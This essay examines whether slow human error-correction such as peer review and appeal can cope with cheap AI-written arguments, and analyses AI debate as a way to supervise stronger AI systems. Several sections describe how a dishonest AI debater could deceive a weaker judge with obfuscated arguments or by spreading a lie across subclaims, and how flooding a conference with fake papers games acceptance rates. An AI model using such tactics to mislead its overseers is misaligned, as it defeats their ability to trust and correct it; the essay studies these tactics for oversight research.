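# Can Slow Human Error-Correction Cope with Fast, Numerous and Cheaply Copied AI Arguers?

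## How human institutions correct errors, and what they assume about arguers

Scientists and courts use peer review, replication and appeal to find errors in claims they have accepted or are about to accept. These procedures are slow, and they developed when an arguer was a person who had spent time on a claim and the people testing such claims could read most of what came in. An arguer here is anyone who puts forward a claim with reasons, such as an author, a litigant or someone reporting a software bug. AI systems can now write plausible arguments, sound and unsound, in minutes and for very little money. Whether the old procedures can cope is a practical question for journals, courts and websites. It also matters to AI researchers, because in AI debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems, machines argue before a judge and are trained on the judge's verdicts.

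### Peer review, appeal and replication

A journal editor who receives a promising paper sends it to specialists in the subject, usually two or three and usually unpaid. Submission triggers this review, whether or not anyone suspects an error. Reviewers look for gaps in the reasoning and weaknesses in the method, but they seldom rerun an experiment or verify every line of a proof. A first decision takes weeks in some fields and most of a year in others. If the reviewers find a serious flaw, the editor rejects the paper or asks for repairs, and a rejected author may well try another journal. If a flaw is found after publication, the journal can issue a correction or a retraction, which is a notice that readers should no longer rely on the paper. A retracted paper generally stays online with the notice attached.

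Courts of appeal review a judgment only if the losing party appeals, within a deadline that is often about a month, and says what the error was. The higher judges then read the record and the written arguments. In common-law countries they mostly look for errors of law and leave the first court's findings of fact alone unless those are plainly wrong. An appeal commonly takes many months and can take years. If it succeeds, the court reverses the judgment or sends the case back. Judges can also suspend a judgment while the appeal is pending, which has no equivalent in science.

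In a replication, a second team repeats a study to see whether it gets the same result. Nobody is obliged to do this. Teams replicate a study because they doubt the result or want to build on it, and the work can take years and cost as much as the original. A failed replication rarely settles the question at once, since the original team can reply that the second team did something differently. Meanwhile, the original paper usually stays in the literature and other researchers keep citing it.

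These procedures assign their checkers (the people or tools that test claims) in different ways. Peer review spreads them thinly over every submission, while appeal and replication concentrate them on claims that somebody has a reason to attack. Both approaches are limited by checking capacity, the hours of competent checking available in a given period.

### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

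According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Mathematicians had known the problem since 1852. Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, announced a proof in *Nature* on 17 July 1879 and published it in full that year in the *American Journal of Mathematics*. A mathematician named Story read the paper before publication and made some simplifications, according to the University of St Andrews' *The four colour theorem*, but he missed a gap in the proof.

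Kempe's idea was to colour the map with one country missing, and then fit that country back in. He showed, correctly, that every map has at least one country with five neighbours or fewer. He removed such a country, X, and assumed that the rest of the map was already properly coloured with four colours. If X's neighbours have only three of the colours, X can take the fourth. If they have all four, Kempe exchanged two colours, such as red and green, throughout a connected region of red and green countries, which leaves the map properly coloured. A well-chosen swap can turn X's red neighbour green, for example, which frees red for X.

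With four neighbours this always works. With five, Kempe needed two swaps together in one case. Two of X's neighbours are blue, and he turned one green with a blue-green swap and the other yellow with a blue-yellow swap, which should leave blue for X. Either swap is harmless alone, but Sipka explains in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* that the two regions can touch. A green country in one and a neighbouring yellow country in the other can then both turn blue, which spoils the colouring.

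Nobody noticed the error for eleven years. Sipka suggests this was because Kempe's sixteen diagrams are all fairly simple, with none testing the argument on a difficult map, and because the paper is almost entirely prose, which makes it hard to verify. In the meantime, Kempe won great acclaim, including a fellowship of the Royal Society, and published two improved versions. Then in 1890 Percy Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, published a map on which the double swap fails. He called his own paper "rather destructive than constructive", but he also rescued enough of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. Kempe himself reported the error to the London Mathematical Society and said that he could not fix it.

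News of the error did not spread well. In 1896 the mathematician de la Vallée Poussin pointed it out again, apparently unaware of Heawood's paper. The theorem was still true, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with 1,200 hours of computer time. Wilson, in a history of the problem, traces several ideas in their proof back to Kempe's failed one. Other mathematicians could not verify the new proof directly by hand, and their doubts subsided only after it was independently verified.

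### What the procedures take for granted

The flaw in Kempe's argument took eleven years to find, even though he was about as easy to correct as an arguer could be. But this is one famous case, so it cannot establish the usual detection delay, the time between the acceptance of an argument and the discovery of its flaw.

Writing a proof that can get past a competent reader takes skill and weeks of work, which keeps a lot of bad arguments from ever being written. Reviewers depend on this filter without having to think about it, even though it is imperfect. Mathematicians, for example, have always received letters from people who claim to have squared the circle.

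Serious attempts on the problem also came slowly enough for interested people to read them. Reading takes up most of the time or money needed to establish whether an argument is sound. Reviewers can spend a day on each paper only if no more papers arrive each day than there are reviewers free to read them.

Human institutions also assume that arguers can be identified and have something to lose. Kempe was well known, and he protected his reputation fairly well by admitting his error. A journal can ask a known author for the data, and a court can fine a known lawyer, but both can do little about an arguer who loses nothing by being wrong and returns under another name.

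Finally, the error did little damage while it lasted. Mathematicians believed a bad proof of a true statement, and nobody's safety depended on it. The assumption that errors do little damage before they are corrected was never entirely safe, even among humans. Doctors can act on an unsound medical study for years before anyone repeats it, and a prisoner can serve much of a sentence before winning an appeal. Slow correction is tolerable when the harm done in the meantime is small or reversible, but people have often accepted it when the harm was serious and irreversible.

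### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how a person can supervise a system that knows more than the person does. They proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to a judge who is weaker than they are in knowledge or reasoning. The judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

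"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters recommending a holiday, one in Alaska and the other in Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one side can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one sequence of objections and replies, not everything that could be said about Alaska and Bali, and treats it as evidence about the others, assuming that a strong opponent would have chosen the most damaging one.

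A mathematical example shows how much work this can save the judge. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and Bob says she is lying. Alice must then state how many are in the lower half of the range, which also implies a figure for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two figures is false too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the half he picks, and after about thirty rounds they are arguing over a single number, so the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. Now suppose the debaters have unlimited ability but the judge can do only quick checks, in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The same method can then settle every problem in the class called PSPACE. Without a debate, the same judge checking one proposed answer can settle only the problems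 in NP, a class widely believed to be much smaller.

The verdict then becomes the reward, the score that changes how the system behaves afterwards. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes the human approving one of the answers and thereby allocating reward to the system that produced it. This makes the judge's role very different from that of a judge in court. Elizabeth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, told Filan in an interview that a single debate gives no particular reason to trust the winning answer. The aim is to train on a great many verdicts, until the system gives correct answers because those are the ones that win. Once trained, the system can answer without a debate.

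All of this rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which they treat as something to test. In their small experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, with the liar committed to one false answer in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That is encouraging, but neither debater could fake a pixel, and most arguments rely on things that can be faked.

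The designers of debate look to human institutions because people have been doing something similar for centuries. In a trial, expert witnesses explain technical matters to judges and jurors who know nothing about the subject. Irving and colleagues write that knowing when legal argument does and doesn't reach the truth would help in designing debates between machines. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposes experiments with people in all the roles, and lists peer review and expert panels among the things that might make judges better. It also reports an informal trial run on a question in theoretical computer science. The lay judge misunderstood the question, the honest expert never realised it, and the judge picked the liar.

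Some newer evidence supports using several judges, as a jury does. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the accuracy of human judges rose from 45.8% to 65.3% under weighted voting, but no method of pooling the votes of weaker language models significantly improved their accuracy.

The designers name several limits to the analogy. A defence lawyer has to defend the client, whereas an AI debater may choose which answer to defend, and both debaters may choose the same one. Barnes told Filan that people have never tried very hard to design the rules of human debate for truthfulness, so the dismal state of political argument is weaker evidence against AI debate than it seems. She also pointed out that researchers can question a saved copy of an AI debater from earlier in the exchange to try to catch it changing its story, which they can't do with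 a human witness.

Still, journals, courts and websites at least have a record to study, and there is little other evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using this family of oversight protocols in production, and no known literature on how to extend human oversight to large volumes of AI output.

### Volume, delay and obfuscation

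"Too many bad arguments" can describe at least three problems, and an institution can have one without the others.

Volume means more arguments arrive than the checkers can read, as when a journal whose reviewers can handle a hundred papers a month receives a thousand. Delay means the flaw comes to light too late. Kempe's error stood for eleven years, although one map is enough to expose it. Obfuscation means nobody can refute the argument with a reasonable amount of work, even when they know it is wrong. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, gives the example of a debater who claims that a very large number has no prime factors because it has none below some value X and none above X. The opponent knows that one of the two statements is false but cannot tell which without factoring the number.

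Barnes and Christiano support their worry by noting that mathematicians have believed incorrect proofs for years. Kempe's proof was one such proof, but it was not an obfuscated argument in their sense, because nobody suspected it and a single map was enough to refute it. People suspect an obfuscated argument from the beginning, but their suspicion does not help them find the flaw. It is uncertain how often this would happen in practice. Barnes told Filan that her team had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce such arguments.

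A remedy for one of these problems does not necessarily help with the others. A limit on how many papers each person can submit in a given period would reduce the number editors receive, but it would not have helped in Kempe's case, because he submitted only one. A tool that reads every paper overnight shortens the delay for errors it can recognise, but does not help with obfuscated arguments. Better methods for analysing obfuscated arguments may well require more hours per argument, which would make any shortage of reviewers worse.

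People who think about these problems hold roughly four views. Some think that once a plausible argument takes almost no effort to write, no realistic number of human reviewers can keep up. Others reply that AI has made criticism easier too, so AI checkers can keep pace with AI arguers. A third group wants to make arguing harder again, through fees, quotas or a duty to review other people's work, so that weak arguers have a reason to stay away. A fourth group thinks that, whatever happens to journals and courts, AI training cannot rely on late correction, because a wrong verdict has already changed the system by the time anyone finds the mistake.

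## The view that cheap arguments overwhelm human checking

People who hold this view start from the difference in cost between writing a paper and checking it. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (Shan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that The AI Scientist, an early automated research system, could write a whole paper for an estimated $15. A day of a specialist's time spent checking that paper is worth far more. If papers get cheaper and checking does not, reviewers eventually run out of hours. They add that editors also lose the clues they used to decide where to spend those hours, and that careless reviewing then attracts more weak papers.

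### More papers than hours

Suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers a month, each needing 10 hours of checking, and its reviewers can supply 12,000 hours a month. Checking every paper takes 10,000 hours, which leaves 2,000 to spare. If submissions double and the number of reviewers stays the same, the papers need 20,000 hours. If the editor insists on 10 hours per paper, the reviewers fall 8,000 hours short each month and 800 papers get no review. If the editor spreads the time evenly instead, each paper gets 6 hours.

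If reviewers spend the full 10 hours on each paper, 9,600 papers are waiting after a year, and clearing them would take eight months even if nobody submitted anything else. Cutting reviews to 6 hours keeps decisions on time, but reviewers then miss any flaw that takes 8 hours to find. This is arguably worse than a backlog, because missed flaws are harder to notice.

The trouble in this example begins at 1,200 papers a month. Below that number the journal can absorb growth without any loss, and growth may even help, since the editor has more good papers to choose from. *A scoping review of simulation models of peer review* describes a model by Tan and colleagues in which journal quality rose with submissions up to a saturation point and fell beyond it. A journal that has coped with growth for decades may therefore be close to its saturation point.

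In practice, editors reject many papers without sending them to reviewers (desk rejection) and save the time for papers that look promising. An editor who is good at this could cope with twice as many submissions, but the pessimists argue that AI makes editors worse at it.

### When effort stops being a sign of quality

A costly signal is a feature that indicates quality because weak arguers find it hard to produce. For example, a careful reply to a particular job advert takes the applicant some time to write, but the employer can recognise it in seconds.

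The best measurements of what happens to such a signal come from Freelancer.com, a hiring website where employers post small jobs and freelancers reply with a short written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, collected about 61,000 posts for coding jobs from January 2021 to July 2024, along with 2.7 million applications, and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A language model scored a large sample of the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on how closely they addressed the particular job. Near-copies of earlier proposals got no credit for tailoring.

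Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better, and employers were more likely to hire them. A one-standard-deviation increase in the tailoring score improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. A high score also predicted that the worker would finish the job and earn a five-star rating. Late in the ChatGPT period, the same increase was worth a price cut of $14.85, and the score no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Proposals from the website's own AI writing tool averaged 11.88 points, compared with 5.16 for proposals in the earlier period. Among users of the tool, those who spent less time tended to score higher.

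The average number of applications per job post also rose, from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards. But Galdin and Silbert estimate from click data that the number employers seriously considered rose only from about 12 to 17.

This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of losing the signal from the effects of everything else that changed in those years, so Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' track records on the site helped little, because these and other visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. But the total economic benefit fell by only 1%, and employers came out slightly ahead because they paid lower wages, a saving that a journal doesn't get when it publishes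 a bad proof.

Some evidence of the same thing comes from science. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, cites a study by Kusumegi and colleagues of manuscripts written with and without AI. More sophisticated prose was associated with a higher chance of publication for manuscripts written without AI, but a lower chance for those written with it. Editors who still treat polished writing as a sign of quality may now be favouring weaker papers.

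### Achim's verification bottleneck

Achim, of the University of York, built a mathematical model of what an editor can do about this. Researchers fall into several types, from weak to strong, based on the quality of their projects. Only the researcher knows their own type, but the editor can see the scope they choose for a paper, meaning how broad and ambitious it is. The editor decides the review depth, which is how intensively reviewers examine the paper. Scope and depth together largely determine the verification load, which is the number of reviewer hours the paper takes. A broad paper can take more hours than a narrow one even if reviewers examine it less deeply.

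The editor wants to maximise verified knowledge, the expected scientific value that review establishes. An additional hour on a strong paper establishes more than an hour on a weak one of the same scope and depth, so strong papers should get more scrutiny. But every researcher benefits from deeper review in this model, because it lets them establish more of what they claim. Weak researchers would therefore like to pass as strong ones by writing papers of the same scope. They refrain only if

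*gain from the strong researcher's review ≤ extra cost of writing a paper of that scope.*

Suppose, hypothetically, that the gain from imitation is worth 5 units of effort to a weak researcher, but the additional writing takes 8. The researcher doesn't bother. If AI reduces the effort to 3, imitation becomes worthwhile.

The editor can respond by demanding more scope until imitation again takes too much effort, but reviewers then have to check the extra material. Achim proves that if the editor insists on preserving a fixed gain for the better assignment, the hours required eventually exceed any limit. Alternatively, the editor can make imitation less rewarding by giving strong papers less scrutiny than they deserve and weak papers more. The best policy may combine these methods, and in some cases the editor treats weak and strong researchers alike.

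Either way, deterring imitators takes up some of the time reviewers could have spent on the most valuable checks. Once writing takes little enough effort, further progress means the same reviewer hours establish less knowledge, or at best no more, even though the editor makes the best possible decisions.

Reviewers in the model are volunteers who give less time when an hour of their work achieves less, which reduces verified knowledge further. In one version of the model, this response multiplies the original loss by 2/(2 − e), where e is the percentage by which verified knowledge rises when reviewer hours rise by 1%. If e is 0.5, the loss becomes a third larger.

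These losses occur even without a growing number of papers, since the number of researchers stays fixed and each submits one paper. They therefore add to the losses in the capacity calculation, and recruiting enough reviewers to match the growth in submissions would not restore the lost information.

The results reverse if the editor can observe quality directly. Weak researchers then gain nothing from imitation, and easier writing only helps people produce worthwhile research. Verified knowledge and reviewer hours each rise or stay the same. The harm in the model comes from the combination of easy writing and hidden quality.

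Achim's theorem is weaker than his paper's title suggests. The decline begins only beyond some level of technology, which he does not estimate for any real journal, and it can level off. He also assumes that AI does not change the cost of reviewers' time, which people who believe in AI checkers would dispute. AI also saves researchers effort in writing, so society could be better off overall even while journals verify less.

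### Why careless reviewing attracts weak papers

So far the authors have not reacted to the quality of reviewing. *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review* (Bergstrom and Gross, 2026) models what happens when they do. An elite journal has a fixed number of places, and each author has a finished paper and a rough idea of how good it is. Submitting has a downside for the author, including the delay if the journal says no. The author submits if the chance of acceptance is greater than the downside divided by the reward. The threshold is a 20% chance if publication is worth five times the downside, and 10% if it is worth ten times.

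Authors therefore do much of the journal's sorting by not submitting papers they expect to fail. This depends on reviewers being accurate. When reviews become more random, a weak paper has a better chance of being accepted, so more authors submit one. Editors must then ask their best reviewers to do more or turn to less qualified ones. This makes reviews even more random, which attracts more weak submissions.

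In the invented journal, this means that review time might fall below 6 hours per paper. If authors notice that reviewers are missing more errors and submissions rise to 2,400, each paper gets 5 hours.

In Bergstrom and Gross's model, the loop settles at a new level rather than running out of control, with more submissions than the original disturbance would have caused alone. The loop also makes a temporary surge fade more slowly. Having several elite journals strengthens the effect, because a rejected author can send the same paper to another journal, where new reviewers start over. If reviews are very random, an author learns little from one rejection, so trying again is reasonable.

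Bergstrom and Gross blame the trouble in their model on the growing career rewards for publishing in top journals, the increase in the number of journals, and competition for the same reviewers, not on AI. AI could plausibly set off the same loop by adding papers or by making submission less work. But they treat the quality of each paper as given, so they cannot show what happens when AI makes weak papers in particular easier to write.

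In their simulations of a single journal, desk rejection helps everyone. Readers get better papers, authors get fewer rejections and reviewers have less to read. Desk rejection is less effective when journals share reviewers. A journal that requests a review gets all the information from it, but tiring out the reviewer is a problem for other journals too. Each journal therefore has a reason to desk-reject too few papers.

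### Denominator gaming

A conference can also make its own position worse by accepting a fixed share of submissions. Shan and colleagues consider one that always accepts 25%, so it accepts 1 paper when it receives 4 and 3 when it receives 12. Suppose the 8 additional papers are AI-written rubbish and reviewers correctly reject every one. All 3 places then go to the original 4 papers, whose acceptance rate rises from 25% to 75% although they are no better.

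More generally, the acceptance rate for genuine papers becomes the fixed rate multiplied by 1 + (fake papers ÷ genuine papers). Somebody could exploit this by flooding a conference with papers meant to be rejected, so that a few others have a better chance of acceptance. Shan and colleagues call this denominator gaming. It lowers standards even when reviewers catch every fake, so better checking of individual papers would not solve the problem.

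The attack depends on organisers keeping to a fixed acceptance rate. Shan and colleagues show that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted an average of 25.5% of papers from 2021 to 2025, with a standard deviation of only about half a percentage point. Rates varied more at ICML and AAAI, two other large AI conferences, with standard deviations of 2.8 and 3.2 points. But stable rates in ordinary years don't show that organisers would keep accepting a quarter of submissions if thousands of worthless papers arrived. They could instead calculate the rate using only papers that pass a first screening. Shan and colleagues warn that the attack is possible but don't claim to have caught anyone doing it.

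When a journal has a fixed number of places, more submissions mean a lower acceptance rate. If it has room for one paper, a rise from 4 submissions to 12 cuts the rate from 25% to about 8%. Jiang (2025), in *Tenure Under Pressure*, simulated 30,000 business academics submitting to 100 journals over six years. The first academics to use AI benefited initially, but acceptance rates fell sharply as submissions grew, and academics still working towards a permanent post did especially badly. Jiang expects desk rejection to be the tightest bottleneck. Editors often make that decision from the title, abstract and cover letter, which are among the easiest parts of a submission for AI to polish.

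### Replies to the pessimists

The capacity arithmetic assumes that every bad paper needs its own refutation. This may well be wrong for papers from the same few AI systems, which could repeat the same mistakes. Heawood's map, for instance, refutes every proof that relies on Kempe's double swap. Suppose the 1,000 additional papers at the invented journal fall into 50 groups of 20, and each group shares a fatal flaw. If reviewers spend 10 hours on one paper in each group and half an hour confirming the flaw in each of the others, they need 975 hours instead of 10,000, which brings the journal back within its capacity.

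This is probably the most important reply to the volume argument, but it depends on reviewers recognising that the papers belong together. Galdin and Silbert found that the scores of job proposals varied more with AI than before. Those scores measure tailoring, not reasoning, so the varied texts could still share the same errors. Papers with different wording but the same errors would be harder to group, because a reviewer would have to understand each argument before noticing that it contains a familiar error.

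Refutations also have to reach the people who need them, and Heawood's apparently did not reach de la Vallée Poussin. Journals waste effort in a similar way when they commission new reviews of a paper that another journal has already rejected. Bergstrom and Gross recommend sharing those reviews, which would let later journals use an earlier refutation of the same paper. Their model does not cover reusing a refutation for different papers with the same flaw.

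Shared flaws can also do harm. If reviewers miss the error in the first paper, they may well miss it in the other nineteen, and readers then mistake the agreement of twenty papers for independent confirmation. Grouping also saves no time on sound papers, because somebody still has to check the claim each one makes.

Another reply is that spending 10 hours on every paper was never sensible. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) proposes reviewing in stages, with people who have submitted other papers sorting short summaries, at perhaps ten an hour, before anyone reads full papers. At the invented journal, five people could look at each of 2,000 summaries in a total of 1,000 hours, leaving 11,000 hours to give the best 1,100 papers a full review. The early sorting would be crude, but so is the present system. In the paper's model, one full review has a correlation of only about 0.54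 with a submission's true quality. Early sorting as reliable as a single full review would wrongly remove 0.3% of the papers in the top half of one percent.

Judging by those numbers, journals could use their hours much better. But the model includes no low-effort submissions or attempts to game the system, as *Change the Funnel* acknowledges. AI can also write a convincing short summary of poor work. Staged review could cope with twice as many honest papers and still fail against papers designed to look good in six minutes.

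Much therefore depends on what editors can observe. Achim shows that better information at the first screening raises verified knowledge, and that this information becomes more valuable as papers become easier to write. The information has to be something authors cannot fake. A computer check of a formal proof would probably qualify, as would code that reproduces the reported results when someone else runs it. Easily written papers are much less of a threat in subjects where editors can get such evidence than in those where they have to rely on the prose.

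The volume argument also applies poorly to AI debate, because outsiders cannot flood the judge with arguments. Researchers decide how many debates to run, and they can run fewer if the judges fall behind. They still face a trade-off, because training takes a great many verdicts and judges have limited time for each one. However, the loss of signals that take effort to produce applies in full. An AI debater can defend a false answer as fluently as a true one and with about the same effort, so the judge cannot treat length or polish as evidence that an answer is true.

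## The view that AI checkers can keep pace with AI arguers

Optimists point out that AI has made arguments cheaper to check as well as to write. An editor can run another copy of an AI reviewer as easily as an author can run another copy of an AI writer. Suppose an AI review costs $15, roughly what it cost to write a paper with The AI Scientist. The invented journal could then review all 2,000 papers for $30,000 a month. If its human reviewers needed an hour per paper to confirm or dismiss the errors the AI reports, they would use 2,000 of their 12,000 hours.

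Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for the judges in AI debate. People would judge some of the debates, and researchers would train a model to predict how they would judge the rest. The model could be less capable than the debaters if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one.

Optimists also think that finding a flaw is often easier than building an argument, because a critic only has to find one wrong step while an author has to get every step right. *Hard2Verify* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Three AI models solved difficult maths problems and then judged whether each step of their own solutions was correct. All three judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both tasks, so these models must have flagged more wrong steps than right ones.

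Debate also gives the checker an incentive to look hard for errors, because an AI debater wins by exposing one, whereas a journal reviewer gains little. This works only if AI systems get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them, a condition that *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states.

### Following one disputed branch

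Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. Whether a first move is good depends on all the ways the game could continue, and there are far too many to examine. But a novice can watch two very strong players finish one game and count the score. If the player who made the move loses despite playing well afterwards, the move was probably bad.

The same idea works for arguments. Let H be a quick test that the judge can carry out on a question q, an answer x and an objection y. In a debate with one turn each, Alice can win if

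*there is an answer x such that, for every objection y, the answer survives the test H(q, x, y).*

Bob searches through the objections, so the judge only has to test one. Longer debates alternate "there is" and "for every" more times, which lets the method answer any question in PSPACE.

In this theory, even a long chain of reasoning can be checked. In twenty rounds, the halving method from the prime-counting example narrows a dispute over a million-step calculation to a single step.

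For this to work, Bob has to pick the half with the error every time. He can always do so in Irving and colleagues' proof because they assume that both debaters have unlimited computing power. A real debater might know that Alice's conclusion is false without knowing which half is wrong.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate with people. The debaters argued about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so the debated questions were hard for them.

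Barnes and Christiano changed the rules of debate to stop several tricks that dishonest debaters had found. For example, they made debaters set out explicit claims to prevent evasion. They also had a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer questions about it, so that debaters couldn't change what an ambiguous statement meant. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments.

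They show how to build such arguments in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which has about a 50% chance of being true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true therefore can't tell which one to attack. The debater can then defend each claim with a new pair built in a similar way, giving four claims, of which only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and each looks about 99.9% likely to be true.

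A few random checks are unlikely to catch an arguer who needs only one false step in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who examines 10 at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to examine 500 to have an even chance. Random checks work better against careless arguers. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, examining 10 would turn up at least one error about 65% of the time.

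If the judge refused to believe any long argument in which the opponent suspects an error but cannot find it, the judge could end up rejecting honest arguments too, because a dishonest opponent can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments on the same kind of physics problem, and these already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

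Barnes and Christiano do not think their example of a large number and its prime factors would fool a judge in practice. An honest debater could explain that proving a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They think the physics arguments are harder to tell from honest ones, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

### When extra checkers help

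Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and a checker needs an hour to test each one. A hundred copies of the checker, each testing ten steps, can cover the whole argument in ten hours, and they will find any error if their tests are reliable. Copying the checker is enough in this case because the only problem is the number of steps.

Copies are less useful as second opinions. If five independent checkers each have a 50% chance of noticing an error, the chance that they all miss it is about 3%. Five copies of one AI system may share the same blind spots, and if they all miss the same errors, the chance stays at 50%.

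Extra checkers don't help when nobody can test a step in a reasonable amount of time. A number like the one in Barnes and Christiano's example has more than 600 digits. If a million checkers divide up the possible factors, each still has far too many to try, and no known method makes the search practical.

The physics arguments fall somewhere in between, because a checker could find the error by going over every claim. But the debater only has to write out the branch the opponent chooses to pursue. With two new claims in each round, the debater writes only twenty more claims over ten more rounds, while the number a checker would have to go over grows by a factor of 1,024. Checkers can therefore fall behind even if they cost no more to run than arguers.

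*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes one solution, a debate in which one AI writes out every step of its work, another names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks that step. For example, an AI reviewing the research on caffeine and learning might judge whether each study has clear flaws. If its opponent points to one study that it misjudged, a person only has to read that study. An honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if a dishonest opponent uses vastly more.

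However, writing everything out can take too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI whose steps are too difficult for people to judge. If it needs 1,000 steps to reach an answer, and each takes another 1,000 to explain to a person, the full explanation has a million steps. If the AI instead writes an outline and explains only the step that its opponent disputes, it writes 2,000 steps. But the opponent may not know which step of the outline is wrong, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

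### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the outline but no longer ask the opponent to find the error. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each subclaim is to be true, and it is up to Alice to find fault with his estimates. A debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
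2. Alice says whether Bob's figure is too high, too low or about right. She also offers a few subclaims that together settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The scoring system compares Bob's earlier figure with what his new figures imply. If the earlier one was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains points and Bob loses the same number. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
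5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. Once the subclaims are simple enough, the human judge rules on one of them, and the scoring system compares Bob's figure with the ruling.

Alice also gets a reward at the start, which is larger on average if Bob thinks her answer is likely to be correct.

Suppose Alice gives a false answer and supports it with ten subclaims, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can say that her answer is wrong and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true, without contradicting himself. Alice picks a subclaim, says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on it. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true and she gains 0.1. Once in ten times it is false and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

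*0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.*

She does no better by saying 90% is too high. Obfuscation doesn't help her, because she has to know more than Bob about where the error is.

If Alice is honest and Bob wrongly says that her answer is false, he either keeps lying until the judge rules against him or starts telling the truth, at which point his figures stop matching. Alice can gain in both cases. The stakes rise every round, so what she wins when she catches him outweighs any earlier losses.

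But Bob can hide a big lie by spreading it across the subclaims as small errors. If all ten subclaims are true, he can still give each one 90%, as he did when one was false. He is then completely wrong about the answer but only 0.1 off on each subclaim. After three rounds of this, he may be only 0.001 off on the claim that reaches the judge.

This is the reason for the stability condition. It requires that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

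*probability that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε.*

The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument. For Alice's ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. Arguments from many pieces of evidence are more stable. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Critics would have to overturn 10 of the 40 to remove the majority, so each favourable study would need a 25% chance of being overturned before the conclusion was certain to fall, and ρ is 4.

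Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about a debate with d levels of subclaims. If Alice knows the answers to her subclaims and has a stable way to divide up the problem, she can expect a score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, however Bob plays. And whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average score to at most

*(share of her answers that are correct) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + a small margin.*

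Bob can shrink the margin by doing more work. Frequent lying therefore earns Alice less than honesty does.

The size of this difference affects how quickly a system can learn from it. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, and this happens over three levels, there are 1,000 simple claims at the bottom. If Bob challenged subclaims at random, he would find a single error about once in 1,000 debates. If ρ is 4, useful feedback comes after roughly 4³, or 64, debates, ignoring constant factors.

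The limit on dishonest scores holds even without stability. But if Alice has only an unstable argument, Bob can defeat it even if it is right. For example, in a code review, Bob can rate a tangled program as unlikely to work without finding a bug, so Alice needs enough tests to show that it works even if some of them are unreliable.

This proof was hard to check. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that caused an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun found and fixed the error and are now co-authors. The corrected version is dated July 2026, thirteen months after Brown-Cohen and colleagues first posted the paper.

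### What the guarantee leaves open

One published objection is that this result should not much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell a dishonest argument from an honest one that is just as long and delicate. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting both, which is roughly how prover-estimator debate treats unstable arguments. So an honest expert whose only argument is a long chain of necessary steps may still lose.

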